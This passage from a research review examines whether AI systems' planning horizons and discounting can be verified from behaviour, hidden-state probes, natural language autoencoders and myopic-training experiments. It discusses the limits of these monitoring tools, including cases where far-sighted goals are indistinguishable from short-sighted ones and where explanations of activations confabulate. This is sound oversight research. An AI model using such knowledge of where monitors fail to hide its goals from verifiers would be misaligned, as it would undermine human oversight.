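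In *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2025) examine a simpler kind of present bias, in which later rewards have weights βδ, βδ², βδ³ and so on. Even with helpful assumptions, realistic amounts of data determine the product βδ much more precisely than β or δ separately. They suggest looking instead for agents that restrict their own future options. The sophisticated agent in the gym example would pay up to 1 at the start for a contract that forced it to exercise, whereas an exponential discounter that didn't value contracts for their own sake would pay nothing.

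### Comparing agents that share a reward

An agent with a different discount factor needs a specially tailored reward function to match the observed behaviour. If several agents with different discount factors are known to share one reward function, that function has to fit all of their behaviour at once. Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, tested how much this constraint helps. They simulated three "experts" in each of three small environments and tried to recover the shared reward function and the discount factors together.

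One of their methods uses only the best action in each state. In the simplest environment it estimated the discount factors at about 0, 0.35 and 1. It put them in the right order but got the values wrong, as it did in the other two environments.

More information about the experts narrowed down their discount factors. When the experts chose noisily and the researchers knew the exact probability of each action, the researchers checked every combination of three discount factors in steps of 0.01, and only the true combination was consistent with a shared reward function. With just two experts in the simplest environment, every pair of discount factors was consistent with one, so the data didn't even show which expert was more patient. About 40% of the resulting reward functions transferred badly to new tasks.

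Three experts are therefore enough in these environments, given perfect data. In practice, the second method accepts small mismatches, which lets in more solutions. The starting assumption is a bigger obstacle for AI systems, because a verifier would need several models that have exactly the same goals but discount differently, and would have to know this in advance.

### Assumptions that narrow the answer

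Knowing the rewards is the most direct help in identifying γ. Samiei and colleagues give a second fork, where the agent chooses between 10 now and a delayed jackpot worth 200γ⁴ after discounting. An agent that waits for the jackpot must have γ above about 0.47. If the same agent goes left in the first fork, its γ must also be either below 0.28 or above 0.72, so it must be above 0.72.

*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) describes a related approach that uses behaviour on tasks with known rewards to learn how the agent turns rewards into actions. For a trained AI model, though, the rewards that developers set may not match the model's goals, as Carlsmith's gold-coin example showed. Any discount rate measured from a language model's choices between sooner and later sums relies on the similar assumption that the model values the sums as stated.

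Economists often look for a variable that changes the future payoff but not the present one. The resale price of a textbook is an example, because it matters to a buyer only later. Buyers who respond strongly to it presumably care about the future, but Abbring and Daljord show that such a variable usually narrows the discount factor to a finite set of values, which may contain more than one. As in the first fork, the discounted value of a mixed series of gains and losses can rise and then fall as γ increases, so two values of γ can predict the same response. In some problems, such as deciding when to stop an activity for good, only one value of γ fits.

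Assuming a particular formula for the rewards can also narrow the answer to a single discount factor. But according to Abbring and Daljord, earlier work found that this result depends on knowing the distribution of the random influences on choice. With almost no restrictions on that distribution, every discount factor again fits the observed behaviour.

Varying the environment also helps. For example, an experimenter could move the later reward in the first worked example from three steps away to six and keep the immediate reward at 1.

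| Agent | Value of waiting 3 steps | Value of waiting 6 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Later reward 2, γ = 0.9 | 1.46 | 1.06 |
| Later reward 10, γ = 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.16 |
| γ = 0, reward of 1.46 for the act of waiting | 1.46 | 1.46 |

The second agent now takes the 1, while the other two still wait. If the experimenter then moved the reward to seven steps, waiting would be worth about 0.96 to the first agent, and only the γ = 0 agent would still wait.

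This test works only if the short-sighted agent's reward stays the same when the delay changes. If a screen displays the delay, the display is part of the state, and a short-sighted twin can have one reward for waiting when the screen shows 3 and another when it shows 6. The same problem always arises with a language model, because its prompt describes the situation. Each prompt is a different state, so one short-sighted twin can match the model's behaviour on all of them. Varied prompts are informative only if the observer assumes that the model's rewards don't depend on the description in this way.

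Armstrong and Mindermann make a related point about irrational agents. An observer can work out the rewards of an agent that always acts optimally by watching it in enough environments. But if the observer doesn't know how the agent's planning goes wrong, more environments may not help, because the same behaviour could also come from a different planner with a different reward, or even the opposite one.

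### What internals could add

Two networks that behave identically may compute their choices differently. In the first worked example, a network could use several methods to assign waiting a value of 1.46. It could represent a reward of 2 and a delay of three steps, and multiply the reward by 0.9 three times. It could simulate the three steps one after another and find the reward at the end. Or it could look up a stored estimate of 1.46 from training, with no representation of the later reward.

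Researchers could tell some of these apart by changing the network's hidden states. If they changed the represented reward from 2 to 1, a network of the first kind would compute a value of 0.73 for waiting and choose the immediate reward instead. Changing the simulated second step would disrupt a network that simulates. Neither change would affect a network that looks up a stored number.

The stored number is the hardest to distinguish from the twin's reward. In both cases, the network attaches the number 1.46 to waiting and compares it with 1. The difference may lie in how training produced the number, and a snapshot of the network's activity may not show that. If an agent has an internal signal that tracks value across many states, researchers can fit a discount curve to it, but they still have to show that the signal represents expected future reward.

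Far-sighted competence requires some knowledge of the world, however the agent stores it. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove this in *General agents contain world models* for agents that can pursue many different goals. Each goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences, and the agent's success rate is never more than a set fraction below the best possible. The proof uses goals that the agent can achieve by either of two routes. The agent's first move shows which route is more likely to work, and enough of these choices reveal the probability of each event in the environment.

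For an event with true probability P, the error in the recovered probability is at most

√( 2P(1−P) / ((n−1)(1−δ)) )

where δ is the largest allowed shortfall in the success rate. With P = 0.5 and a perfect agent, the error is at most 0.1 for goals of 51 sub-goals and 0.05 for goals of 201. Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of the method on a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The average error fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals, even though every agent failed completely at some goals.

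A second theorem covers agents whose goals concern only the next state. The same policy can be optimal for such an agent whatever the environment's probabilities are, so its behaviour may reveal nothing about them. Agents therefore need a world model in this sense to reach multi-step goals, but not to reach next-state goals.

The theorems only partly support testing for myopia by searching the network for a world model. An agent without a world model can't be competent at a wide range of multi-step goals. But an agent with one may still care only about the present, since nothing stops a short-sighted agent from learning more than it needs. In the extreme case, the γ = 0 twin of a far-sighted agent has the same policy, so the method would recover the same world model from it.

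Richens and colleagues also point out that their result shows the policy contains a world model but doesn't show that the agent uses it to plan. Their proof assumes that the agent can see the full state of its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) removes that assumption and extends the result to less general agents.

### Whether the goal is in the agent or in the description

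Some philosophers doubt that there is a fact about an agent's goals for either method to find. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that a measure of goal-directedness shows only how well a formal model fits a system. Their main example is a mouse that runs towards cheese in a maze. The mouse might want this piece of cheese or any cheese, and might want to eat it now or secure it for later. An observer can keep refining the description, and the behaviour may fit many versions equally well. This view is consistent with the fact that every far-sighted agent has a short-sighted twin that behaves the same way, and that fact lends it support.

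Rajcic and Søgaard think looking inside the system raises a different problem, because very different mechanisms can produce the same goal-directed behaviour. They cite research on mice in which brain cells tracked progress through a task, which suggests to them that an animal can pursue a goal without representing it. They also trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks. A classifier given the networks' raw weights did no better than chance at identifying which task each had learned.

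That experiment is weak evidence against the methods interpretability researchers use. The classifier had to generalise across separately trained networks from their weights alone, while a probe usually reads the hidden states of one network as it processes known inputs. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that the limits of their classifiers might explain the failure.

The stronger part of their argument is about how to label what researchers find. Whether changing a represented later reward alters a network's choice is a matter of fact, however the observer describes it. But if no such change affects a stored number, the observer has much more freedom to call that number a reward for waiting or an estimate of what comes later.

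## Decoding future text and actions from hidden states

A language model produces one token at a time, but its hidden states may contain information about text it hasn't written yet. To test this, researchers record the hidden states while a model writes and train a probe to predict a later part of the output from them. A probe's success shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it.

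### The next few tokens

In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) asked how much information about the coming text a single hidden state contains. They used GPT-J-6B, an open model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers. Given "Madison Square Garden is located in", the model continues with "New York City". The hidden state at "in" has to support the prediction of "New", but it might also contain information about "York" and "City".

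Two of their four methods were linear probes. The other two transplanted the hidden state into an unrelated run of the model. In one, the researchers gave the model a stock phrase such as "Hello! Could you please tell me more about", replaced the hidden state at the last word with the one from "in", and checked whether the model went on to write "New York City". In the other, they replaced the stock phrase with ten artificial tokens trained to bring out as much information about later text as possible.

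The trained phrase worked best. Its accuracy for the token after next peaked at over 48% in the middle layers, compared with 20.1% for a baseline that used only how often one token follows another. The very next token was easiest to read from the last layer. Accuracy for the token after next also rose with the model's confidence, from 26% when confidence was below 30% to 95% when it was above 90%.

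The study tested predictions up to four tokens ahead, and only at positions where the model had predicted the next token correctly. The trained-phrase method also gave the model the actual tokens in between. "York" is much easier to guess after "New", so the method's accuracy doesn't come entirely from information in the hidden state.

### Tele-Lens: predicting where a chain of reasoning will end

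Many current models write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, tested whether hidden states early in the reasoning already contain its outcome. Their probe, Tele-Lens, takes the hidden state H at one token and one layer and applies

H̃ = GeLU((H + Emb(δ))A)B

P = softmax(H̃L)

Emb(δ) is a learned vector that sets how many tokens ahead the probe predicts. The matrix A compresses the result to 256 numbers, GeLU is a simple nonlinear function, and the matrix B expands the 256 numbers back to the original size. L, the model's own output matrix, which the researchers left unchanged, turns the result into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. A and B together form a *low-rank adapter*, whose narrow middle limits how much the probe can memorise or compute on its own.

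The researchers trained separate adapters for each layer and for each of three targets:

- the next eight tokens
- the total length of the reasoning, for which a layer that outputs a single number replaces L
- the final answer, for which the probe doesn't need Emb(δ)

The experiments used 12 tasks, with up to 4,000 training problems and 500 test problems each. Three of the tasks require an explicit procedure. In Parity, the model must decide whether a given digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a sequence. In Cycle, it gets a list of links and must decide whether two points lie on the same loop. In Subsum, it must find the largest sum of any subsequence in a list of numbers. Five other tasks involve mathematics or logic puzzles, and the last four mostly test knowledge and reading.

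The two models were Qwen3-32B, an open model that reasons before answering, and the smaller Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which the researchers trained on these tasks with reinforcement learning. The smaller model learned to reason in about 1,000 characters, compared with 10,000 or more for Qwen3. Because its reasoning was more stable and direct, the researchers treated its results as an upper bound on planning in these tasks.

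On Parity, the models count through the sequence and then answer. Just after the third-to-last and second-to-last counts, the probe gave the right answer a probability of 0.51 or 0.52 in both models, compared with 0.5 for guessing. After the last count, this rose to 0.97 in the task-trained model and 0.94 in Qwen3-32B. On Cycle, too, the answer became decodable only after the model had written out a complete path or loop.

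The prompt contained the whole sequence of digits, so the models had all the information they needed to work out the answer early. But they also scored near chance on Parity when they had to answer without writing out any reasoning. They apparently can't compute the answer in one pass, so there is no early answer for a probe to find. Xu and colleagues call this a "myopic" horizon, by which they mean a short planning depth. The result doesn't show whether the models give later outcomes any weight.

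On easy questions, by contrast, the probe beat chance within the first few tokens of reasoning. These questions came from CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday multiple-choice questions, and MMLU, a general-knowledge test. But on almost all tasks, the probe's early guess was less accurate than the model's own answer, whether the model answered after full reasoning or with none.

The probe's prediction was still good enough to be useful. Xu and colleagues had the model skip its reasoning whenever the probe's confidence passed a threshold within the first five tokens. With a strict threshold, Qwen3-32B skipped the reasoning on 16.2% of CommonsenseQA questions, 12.4% of MMLU questions and no Parity problems. Average accuracy across the tasks fell by only 0.03 points.

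The other two targets also indicated a short planning depth. In the task-trained model, the correct token was among the probe's top five guesses more than half the time for the next two tokens, and accuracy declined for later ones. The probe predicted tokens further ahead only on tasks such as Parity and Cycle, where the reasoning follows a regular pattern.

The length of the reasoning was hard to predict on most tasks. Parity and Subsum were exceptions, but their reasoning grows with the length of the input, so the probe may only have been reading the input's length. The probe did poorly on Cycle, where the length of the reasoning depends on the path between two points, which is hard to estimate without tracing it.

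### Studies that find more

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, reached a more positive conclusion. They recorded hidden states at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, and trained small nonlinear probes to predict six attributes of the coming response:

- its length
- the number of reasoning steps
- which animal would appear in a story
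- which multiple-choice option the model would pick after an explanation
- whether its answer would be correct
- whether it would take the right side on a factual statement

The probes beat chance on all six in several open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and still did so on a dataset they weren't trained on. Their predictions of response length were much better than the models' own estimates, which in some cases barely correlated with the actual length.

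Dong and colleagues also applied their probes during the response. Accuracy started high, fell in the middle and rose again towards the end. They suggest that a model begins with an overview, then works more locally, and finally has enough context to make the outcome clear. But they had trained these probes on hidden states from the end of the prompt, so the dip might mean only that the model encodes the same information differently in the middle of a response.

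Earlier studies equate successful probing with planning but leave open whether the decoded information influences what the model writes. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) tested this on the animal stories, where the model receives the first sentence of a story and has to add a sentence that introduces an animal. Their probe for the four most common animals reproduced the earlier result for Llama-3-8B, with scores of about 0.6 to 0.7, where 1 is perfect. Results for Qwen3 models varied more.

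They then paired each prompt with another that had led to a different animal. While the model continued the first prompt, they replaced the hidden states at that prompt's last token, in every layer, with those from the second prompt. If those hidden states determined the animal, the model should have written the second prompt's animal. Every model tested did so in fewer than 10% of cases, and in most cases the animal didn't change.

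Hanna and Ameisen also point out that the words before the animal rarely indicate which animal is coming. One model wrote of "a small, curious fox", but many other animals could be small and curious, so the model could have chosen the fox only when it reached that word.

Their experiment doesn't completely rule out an early choice. They replaced the hidden states at only one position, so the model could still use the rest of the first prompt to arrive at the original animal. The experiment does show that the choice isn't fixed at the position where the probe succeeded.

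Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025), in *Parascopes*, tried to decode the entire next paragraph. They recorded the hidden states of Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, at the blank line between two paragraphs. One decoder transplanted these states into a copy of the model with an otherwise empty prompt and had it generate text. The other used a linear map to convert the states into a numerical summary of the paragraph, and a separate program turned that summary into text.

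The researchers scored each result by its similarity to the paragraph the model actually wrote:

| Source of the text | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Empty prompt | 0.20 |
| Transplanted hidden states | 0.43 |
| First five tokens of the real paragraph | 0.50 |
| Linear map | 0.55 |
| Model rerun on all the earlier text | 0.82 |

The hidden states are therefore about as informative as the first five tokens. The linear map got at least the general subject area right 76% of the time, but the text it produced shared details and supporting facts with the real paragraph only 3% of the time. The transplant method got the subject area right 43% of the time and matched details and supporting facts 15% of the time. When the researchers tried to decode an outline of the entire response from its start, they mostly recovered the subject.

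A further test used Gemma-2-9B, a somewhat larger model, and pairs of paragraphs on unrelated topics, such as blockchain followed by ancient Mayan architecture. Text from the transplant method had a similarity to the second topic of 0.12 just before the paragraph break, 0.48 at the break and 0.65 just after it. Pochinkov and colleagues conclude that this model is relatively short-sighted and mostly represents the current paragraph.

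### Decoding a route through a grid

Actions are easier to decode than text because there are fewer possibilities. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B navigate grids ranging from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 cells. The model saw the whole grid as text and reasoned before each one-cell move.

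The researchers trained a decoder to predict the next ten moves from hidden states at three tokens. It output all ten at once so that it couldn't predict later moves from its own earlier predictions, which would have made the sequence look more coherent than the information in the model justified. They ran the test separately on hidden states from just before and just after the reasoning.

| Moves decoded correctly | Before reasoning | After reasoning | Random guessing |
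|---|---|---|---|
| The next move | 40% | 54% | 25% |
| The next four moves | 13% | 9% | 0.4% |
| The next five moves | 6% | 3% | 0.1% |

Accuracy was close to zero beyond about eight moves in both cases. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the model's hidden states from the broad layout towards the next move. In line with this, a probe that reconstructed the grid from the hidden states identified about 75% of the cells correctly before the reasoning and 60% after it.

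Random guessing is a weak baseline here. On an open grid, someone who knew only that the goal was up and to the left could choose between those two directions at random and match four moves about 6% of the time (0.5⁴). The decoder's 13% is higher, but much of it could come from rough information about the goal's location, which the researchers did find in the hidden states. They didn't test whether changing the decoded route would change the agent's moves.

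Once the model has finished reasoning, its own probability for the move it is about to make is close to 1, but the decoder predicted that move only 54% of the time. The decoder therefore can't have used all the information available to the model. Figures like these are lower bounds on what the model represents, so a low one is weak evidence that a model doesn't look ahead.

### Why the results differ

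Some of the apparent disagreement between Xu and colleagues and the other studies arises because the probes predict different things. Like Dong and colleagues, Xu and colleagues used CommonsenseQA, and both groups could partly predict the answer before the model had explained it. A model can often answer such a question in one pass. Parity is different because changing a single digit can reverse the answer, so a rough impression of the sequence doesn't help.

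Broad targets are also easier to decode than exact ones. The opening of a story makes some animals more likely than others, and the subject of a document narrows down what its next paragraph will be about. In the paragraph study, the decoders recovered the subject well but not the details. In the grid study, the model's approximate position and the direction of the goal were enough to make some routes likely.

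How far ahead the predicted text lies also matters. The animal in Dong and colleagues' stories appears in the next sentence, and their multiple-choice answers follow one short sentence of explanation. Xu and colleagues tried to predict the outcome of reasoning that ran to thousands of tokens. Predicting response length may rely on the same shortcut that Xu and colleagues found in Parity, since a prompt often indicates how long the answer needs to be.

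Together, the studies suggest that hidden states often contain the gist of what comes next when the prompt implies it or the model can compute it in one forward pass. The exact result of a long calculation becomes decodable only when the model has nearly finished.

### Turning hidden states into sentences

A probe can detect only what researchers train it to detect. *Natural language autoencoders* remove this restriction by describing a hidden state in ordinary English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic introduced them in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* and used them to inspect Claude models before release.

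The method uses two modified copies of the model under study. The first, the *verbaliser*, receives a hidden state h in place of one of the tokens in a fixed prompt and writes a few short passages about it. The second, the *reconstructor*, sees only those passages and tries to rebuild h as a vector ĥ. Training rewards the verbaliser for text that leads to a close match and adjusts the reconstructor to make the match closer. The score is

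1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average hidden state. A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 is a perfect reconstruction. The autoencoders for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This score does not require the text to be readable or true. The text is readable because the verbaliser was first trained to imitate Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of texts, and a penalty discourages it from drifting away from that style. Claude was instructed to describe in those summaries what a language model would use to predict the next words, so the verbaliser started out with some training in writing forecasts.

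The paper's first example is a rhyming couplet that opens with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Claude Opus 4.6 completes it with a line ending in "rabbit". At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, the verbaliser's text mentioned a rabbit as the likely ending.

The researchers then tested whether this was connected to what the model writes. In the verbaliser's text, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned the original and edited texts into vectors, and the researchers added the difference to the model's hidden state at the line break. When they added enough of it, the model stopped writing "rabbit". The most common endings became "mouse" and "house", as in one completion that compared the man's hunger to "a ferocious mouse".

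This worked about half the time, and some of the lines were odd. When the researchers replaced the hidden state with the reconstructed "mouse" version instead of adding the difference, Opus 4.6 didn't change its ending. The same replacement worked on the older Claude Haiku 3.5, in a layer where earlier research had found the planned rhyme.

"Mouse" also doesn't rhyme with "grab it". If the edit had replaced one planned rhyme with another, the new couplet should still have rhymed. The edit may just have made the word "mouse" more likely, a possibility that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise.

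The researchers answer this with a second experiment, in which the edit doesn't mention the output. A system prompt contained a formula that rewards even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the verbaliser's text and steered the model with the difference, it gave odd numbers more often. The result depended on small details of the set-up, and the researchers couldn't reproduce the model's original behaviour through Anthropic's public service.

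### Whether the text describes the hidden state

The verbaliser never sees the original prompt, but a hidden state contains a lot of information about the text that led to it. Because the verbaliser is a full language model, it could pick up "carrot" and "grab it" from the hidden state and come up with "rabbit" by itself, even if the original model had not. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the verbaliser may infer more than the hidden state contains.

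The method produces some false statements. For the couplet, its output quoted a line about a white jacket that wasn't in the prompt. In a wider check, the researchers found that statements about a text's general theme were more often correct than specific details, and that statements recurring at several tokens were more reliable than isolated ones. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a plain-language announcement of the method, notes that readers can check such errors against the text, but that errors about the model's internal reasoning would be harder to catch.

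Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that this problem is built into the score. A good reconstruction shows that the text contains enough information to identify the right hidden state. A description can do that and still be wrong about what the state does, just as a wrong name can identify a person if everyone uses it. They accept that the reward experiment links the hidden state to the model's choice. But the state could be a belief about reward, a record of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs, and steering would have the same effect in each case.

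Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested a similar idea on one publicly released autoencoder. He used its reconstructor to judge which of two descriptions better fitted a hidden state. The verbaliser's own description beat descriptions of hidden states from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. He then changed a single claim in the verbaliser's description so that it contradicted the conversation. The original beat the altered version only 60.2% of the time in 35 comparisons, with a standard error of 6.7 points, which is compatible with chance (50%).

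All the altered claims were about the content of the conversation, where the truth can be checked. The test doesn't cover claims about the model's internal processing, such as the claim that it plans to end a line with "rabbit", and these are likely to be harder to judge.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026) report more favourable results in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*. They asked the open model Qwen3-8B to identify a blogger's age group, a book's period and an essay writer's native language. The model was usually more accurate when it read the verbaliser's descriptions of its own hidden states than when it read the text itself. The descriptions therefore revealed information that the model had picked up but couldn't report when asked directly.

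The same paper includes a test closer to the question of planning. The researchers gave Qwen3-8B a series of multiple-choice questions with a mark on the correct option, then a last question with the mark on a wrong one. When the model got the last question wrong, they reran that question without the mark to see whether the mark had caused the mistake. A judge then had to decide whether it had, using only the verbaliser's text. Performance stopped improving early in training, and none of the researchers' changes to the method helped.

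Bazzani and Mossing suggest that hidden states may contain little information about what a model would have done under different circumstances. They cite a study by Karvonen and colleagues in which several methods of this kind, including natural language autoencoders, were no better than reading the transcript at predicting whether an edited prompt would change a model's behaviour. This matters for the couplet because the claim that a planned word shapes a line implies that the line would have been different without it.

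The training signal may be part of the problem. According to Bazzani and Mossing, a verbaliser could score well just by repeating the text that produced the hidden state. They also found that late in training the descriptions became less useful for dating a book, even as the reconstructions kept improving. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different signal, based on modelling the whole range of hidden states that fit a description rather than rebuilding a single one. In three families of open models, this slowed the growth of invented claims during training without making the descriptions less useful.

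For now, a verbaliser's text is best treated as a source of hypotheses. The researchers used the mention of "rabbit" to decide where to intervene, and their evidence came from the intervention.

### A predictable future without a plan

Hanna and Ameisen give a simple example of why decoding future tokens from a model's hidden states isn't enough to show that the model plans. Suppose a model prints the even numbers in order, starting from 0. When it has reached 6, a probe could read the current number and predict 8, 10, 12 and any later number. But the model only has to add 2 to the last number. It doesn't need to represent 12 to print 8, and it has no plan to reach 12. A model that always prints the same token is even more predictable, though it plans even less.

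In ordinary text, what has been written so far often determines what comes next well enough for a probe to predict it from information that the model holds for other reasons. The model may hold that information only because it helps with the current token, a possibility that researchers call "breadcrumbs". A powerful probe can also do some of the prediction itself. Pochinkov and colleagues, who define planning as the decodability of future text, list this as a weakness of their own approach.

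One useful control is a predictor that sees only the text. If it does as well as the probe, the hidden states have added nothing that couldn't be predicted from the text. A baseline with an empty prompt is a much weaker control because it lacks both the earlier text and the hidden states.

Failure to decode isn't conclusive either. A probe can miss information that takes an unexpected form or is stored at another position, as the grid decoder evidently did. A verifier therefore can't conclude that a system doesn't look ahead just because a probe finds nothing.

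Decoding also reveals little about discounting or goal scope. Even a perfect decoder of the grid agent's next ten moves wouldn't show how much the agent discounts a goal twenty moves away, or whether its goals extend beyond the current grid. Probes for expected reward come closer to measuring discounting.

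## Training experiments in which the horizon is controlled

Probes can show that a hidden state contains information about later text, but not why. Training experiments can help explain why by controlling which later outcomes can shape a model, then comparing it with a model trained normally.

### How a later token shapes an earlier computation

A language model learns by predicting each token of a text from the tokens before it. At every position, training computes a *loss*, which is high if the model gave the actual next token a low probability. It then computes a *gradient*, which indicates how to change each parameter to reduce the total loss.

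Each loss scores only one prediction, but training can also reward computation that helps predict later tokens. The model uses the hidden states at position 5 to predict token 6, and later positions can also read them through attention. The prediction at position 9 therefore depends partly on them. When training reduces the loss at position 9, the gradient flows back through attention and adjusts the computation at position 5 as well.

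Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, express this as a sum. Let ℓ_j be the loss at position j, and let θ_i be the model's parameters as it uses them at position i. The parameters are the same at every position, but the label i separates their effects. The gradient of the total loss is

Σ_i Σ_{j ≥ i} ∂ℓ_j/∂θ_i

The terms with j = i change the computation at a position to improve the prediction there, while those with j > i change it to improve predictions at later positions. A text with 64 predictions has 64 terms with j = i and 2,016 with j > i, although many of the 2,016 may be tiny.

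Hidden states could contain information that helps later predictions for two reasons. One is *pre-caching*, in which the model computes something at the present position only because it will be useful at later positions. The terms with j > i make this possible. The other is the *breadcrumbs* mentioned earlier, which help the present prediction and happen to help later ones too. In a story about a fox, for example, information about the subject helps to predict both the next word and a word ten tokens later.

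### Training without the later signal

Wu and colleagues separated the two explanations with *myopic training*, which keeps only the terms with j = i. The model can still read its earlier hidden states, but training never adjusts them to improve predictions at later positions. The *myopia gap* is how much higher the loss is after myopic training than after ordinary training.

The first task rewards pre-caching. At each position, a two-layer transformer receives a random number x and a switch. If the switch is off, the correct output is x. If it is on, the correct output is the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers. The easy method is to compute and store each sine when its number arrives, then add up the stored values when the switch is on. A model that hasn't stored them has to compute ten sines in a single layer. The sine of the current number never helps with the current output,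 because the sum covers only earlier numbers.

| Chance that the switch is on | Chance that a stored sine is never needed | Loss after ordinary training | Loss after myopic training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 0.096 | 1.10 |
| 10% | 35% | 0.016 | 0.97 |
| 30% | 3% | 0.0030 | 1.03 |
| 100% | 0% | 0.0074 | 1.26 |

The losses are scaled so that a model that always outputs zero gets a loss of 1.26. Ordinary training produced pre-caching even when a stored sine had a 90% chance of never being useful. In the ordinarily trained models, a linear probe could recover the sine of the current number after the first layer. The probe couldn't have computed the sine itself, because x and sin(10x) have almost no linear relationship here.

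On natural text, the gap was much smaller. Wu and colleagues trained models with the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 design from scratch on texts of 64 tokens. The loss was 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training, compared with 5.33 for a version that couldn't read earlier positions. Myopic training kept about 94% of the benefit of reading earlier positions, which suggests that most of this benefit comes from breadcrumbs in models of this size. The myopic model did slightly better at the start of a text, where it could devote all its computation to the next token, and fell behind as the text got longer.

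The gap could be small even if the ordinary model does a lot of pre-caching, because pre-caching might worsen its present predictions almost as much as it improves later ones. To check this, the researchers trained another model that took its earlier hidden states from the ordinary model and worked only on the next token. Its loss was 3.26, so pre-caching had raised the ordinary model's loss on present predictions by only about 0.02.

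The gap grew with model size from 70 million parameters upwards. The researchers found this by taking models from the Pythia family, with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and training each further in both ways. These models had already had ordinary training, so the gap may partly reflect how well each one adapted to losing a signal it had relied on. The texts were again only 64 tokens long, so the experiment didn't test pre-caching over longer distances.

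### Two jobs for one hidden state

In *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026) argue that predicting the next token and storing information for later ones compete, because the gradients for both tasks adjust the same hidden states. They built a transformer with an extra slot after every token. The model makes its prediction in the extra slot and stores information for later tokens in the token's own slot. Later positions can read only nearby prediction slots, within 64 tokens in the main experiments.

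This design had a lower loss than a standard transformer at all five sizes tested. The advantage grew from 0.042 at 53 million parameters to 0.068 at 1.7 billion. But the extra slot also gives the model an extra step of computation before each prediction, so Monea and colleagues trained a control that used the extra slot for both jobs. The control's loss was about 0.02 higher than the separated model's at every size. By this comparison, the separation itself gives a small, roughly constant benefit, and the growth with scale comes from the extra computation.

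### Features that don't help with the next token

Besides pre-caching, a model can acquire a feature that is useless for the present prediction through *circuit sharing*, which Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) describe in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*. A transformer uses the same parameters at every position, so if a feature helps at position 20, the model may also compute it at position 5, even if no later position uses the result.

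They split the gradient for a given hidden state into three parts:

- the direct part, which comes from the next-token loss at that position
- the pre-cached part, which comes from later losses through attention
- the shared part, which reaches the parameters without passing through that hidden state

To trace where a feature came from, researchers trained a small model, fitted a probe for the feature, and then repeated the training run exactly. At each update, they measured how far each part of the gradient moved the model towards its final version of the feature.

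One experiment trained a model to predict legal next moves in Othello, a board game on an 8 × 8 grid, from only a list of moves. Some occupied squares don't affect which moves are legal next. Probes could still read these squares from the hidden states, though less well than the squares that do. For the squares that don't affect legality, the direct part had no clear effect, the pre-cached part had a small positive effect, and the shared part had a larger one. Finding such a square with a probe is therefore weak evidence that the model computed it for later use.

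Myopic training made models perform much worse in this study. In one toy task, a model sees ten random tokens and must then produce the tokens that most often followed the token "A". Ordinary models got the first of these right 99% of the time, and myopic models 76%. On simple children's stories, the loss was 2.53 with ordinary training and 3.29 with myopic. Probes for parts of speech and grammatical roles worked about equally well in both kinds of model, so simple syntax didn't seem to need pre-caching, but the signal from later tokens helped the model learn how far into the story a token was.

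The gap of 0.76 on children's stories is more than six times the GPT-2 gap, although these models were much smaller. A difference in method may explain part of this. In Wu and colleagues' version, training could still adjust the weights that convert earlier hidden states into a form that attention can read. Rofin and colleagues describe blocking the gradient after that conversion, which also removes most of the signal for those weights. The size of a myopia gap therefore depends on what the training blocks, the model and the data.

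### Pre-cached features and look-ahead in Gemma 2

Retraining a large model in this way would be very expensive, so Rofin and colleagues used a different test on Gemma 2 2B, an open Google model with about 2 billion parameters. They took about 14,500 features that a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool for splitting hidden states into many separate features, had found in one layer. They switched off each feature at one token and measured how much the model's predictions changed. The score for a feature was

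Q = total change in later predictions / change in the next-token prediction

A feature with a high Q matters mainly for later tokens, as a pre-cached feature should. Features with very high or very low Q were more often about code or the formal structure of a text than features with intermediate Q.

The researchers then trained linear maps to predict tokens up to five places beyond the next one, and measured how closely each feature aligned with the directions the maps used. Q correlated negatively with this alignment at every distance, the opposite of what they would expect if pre-caching were the source of look-ahead. Features that served the present token contributed more to predicting later ones, which Rofin and colleagues consider strong evidence for breadcrumbs.

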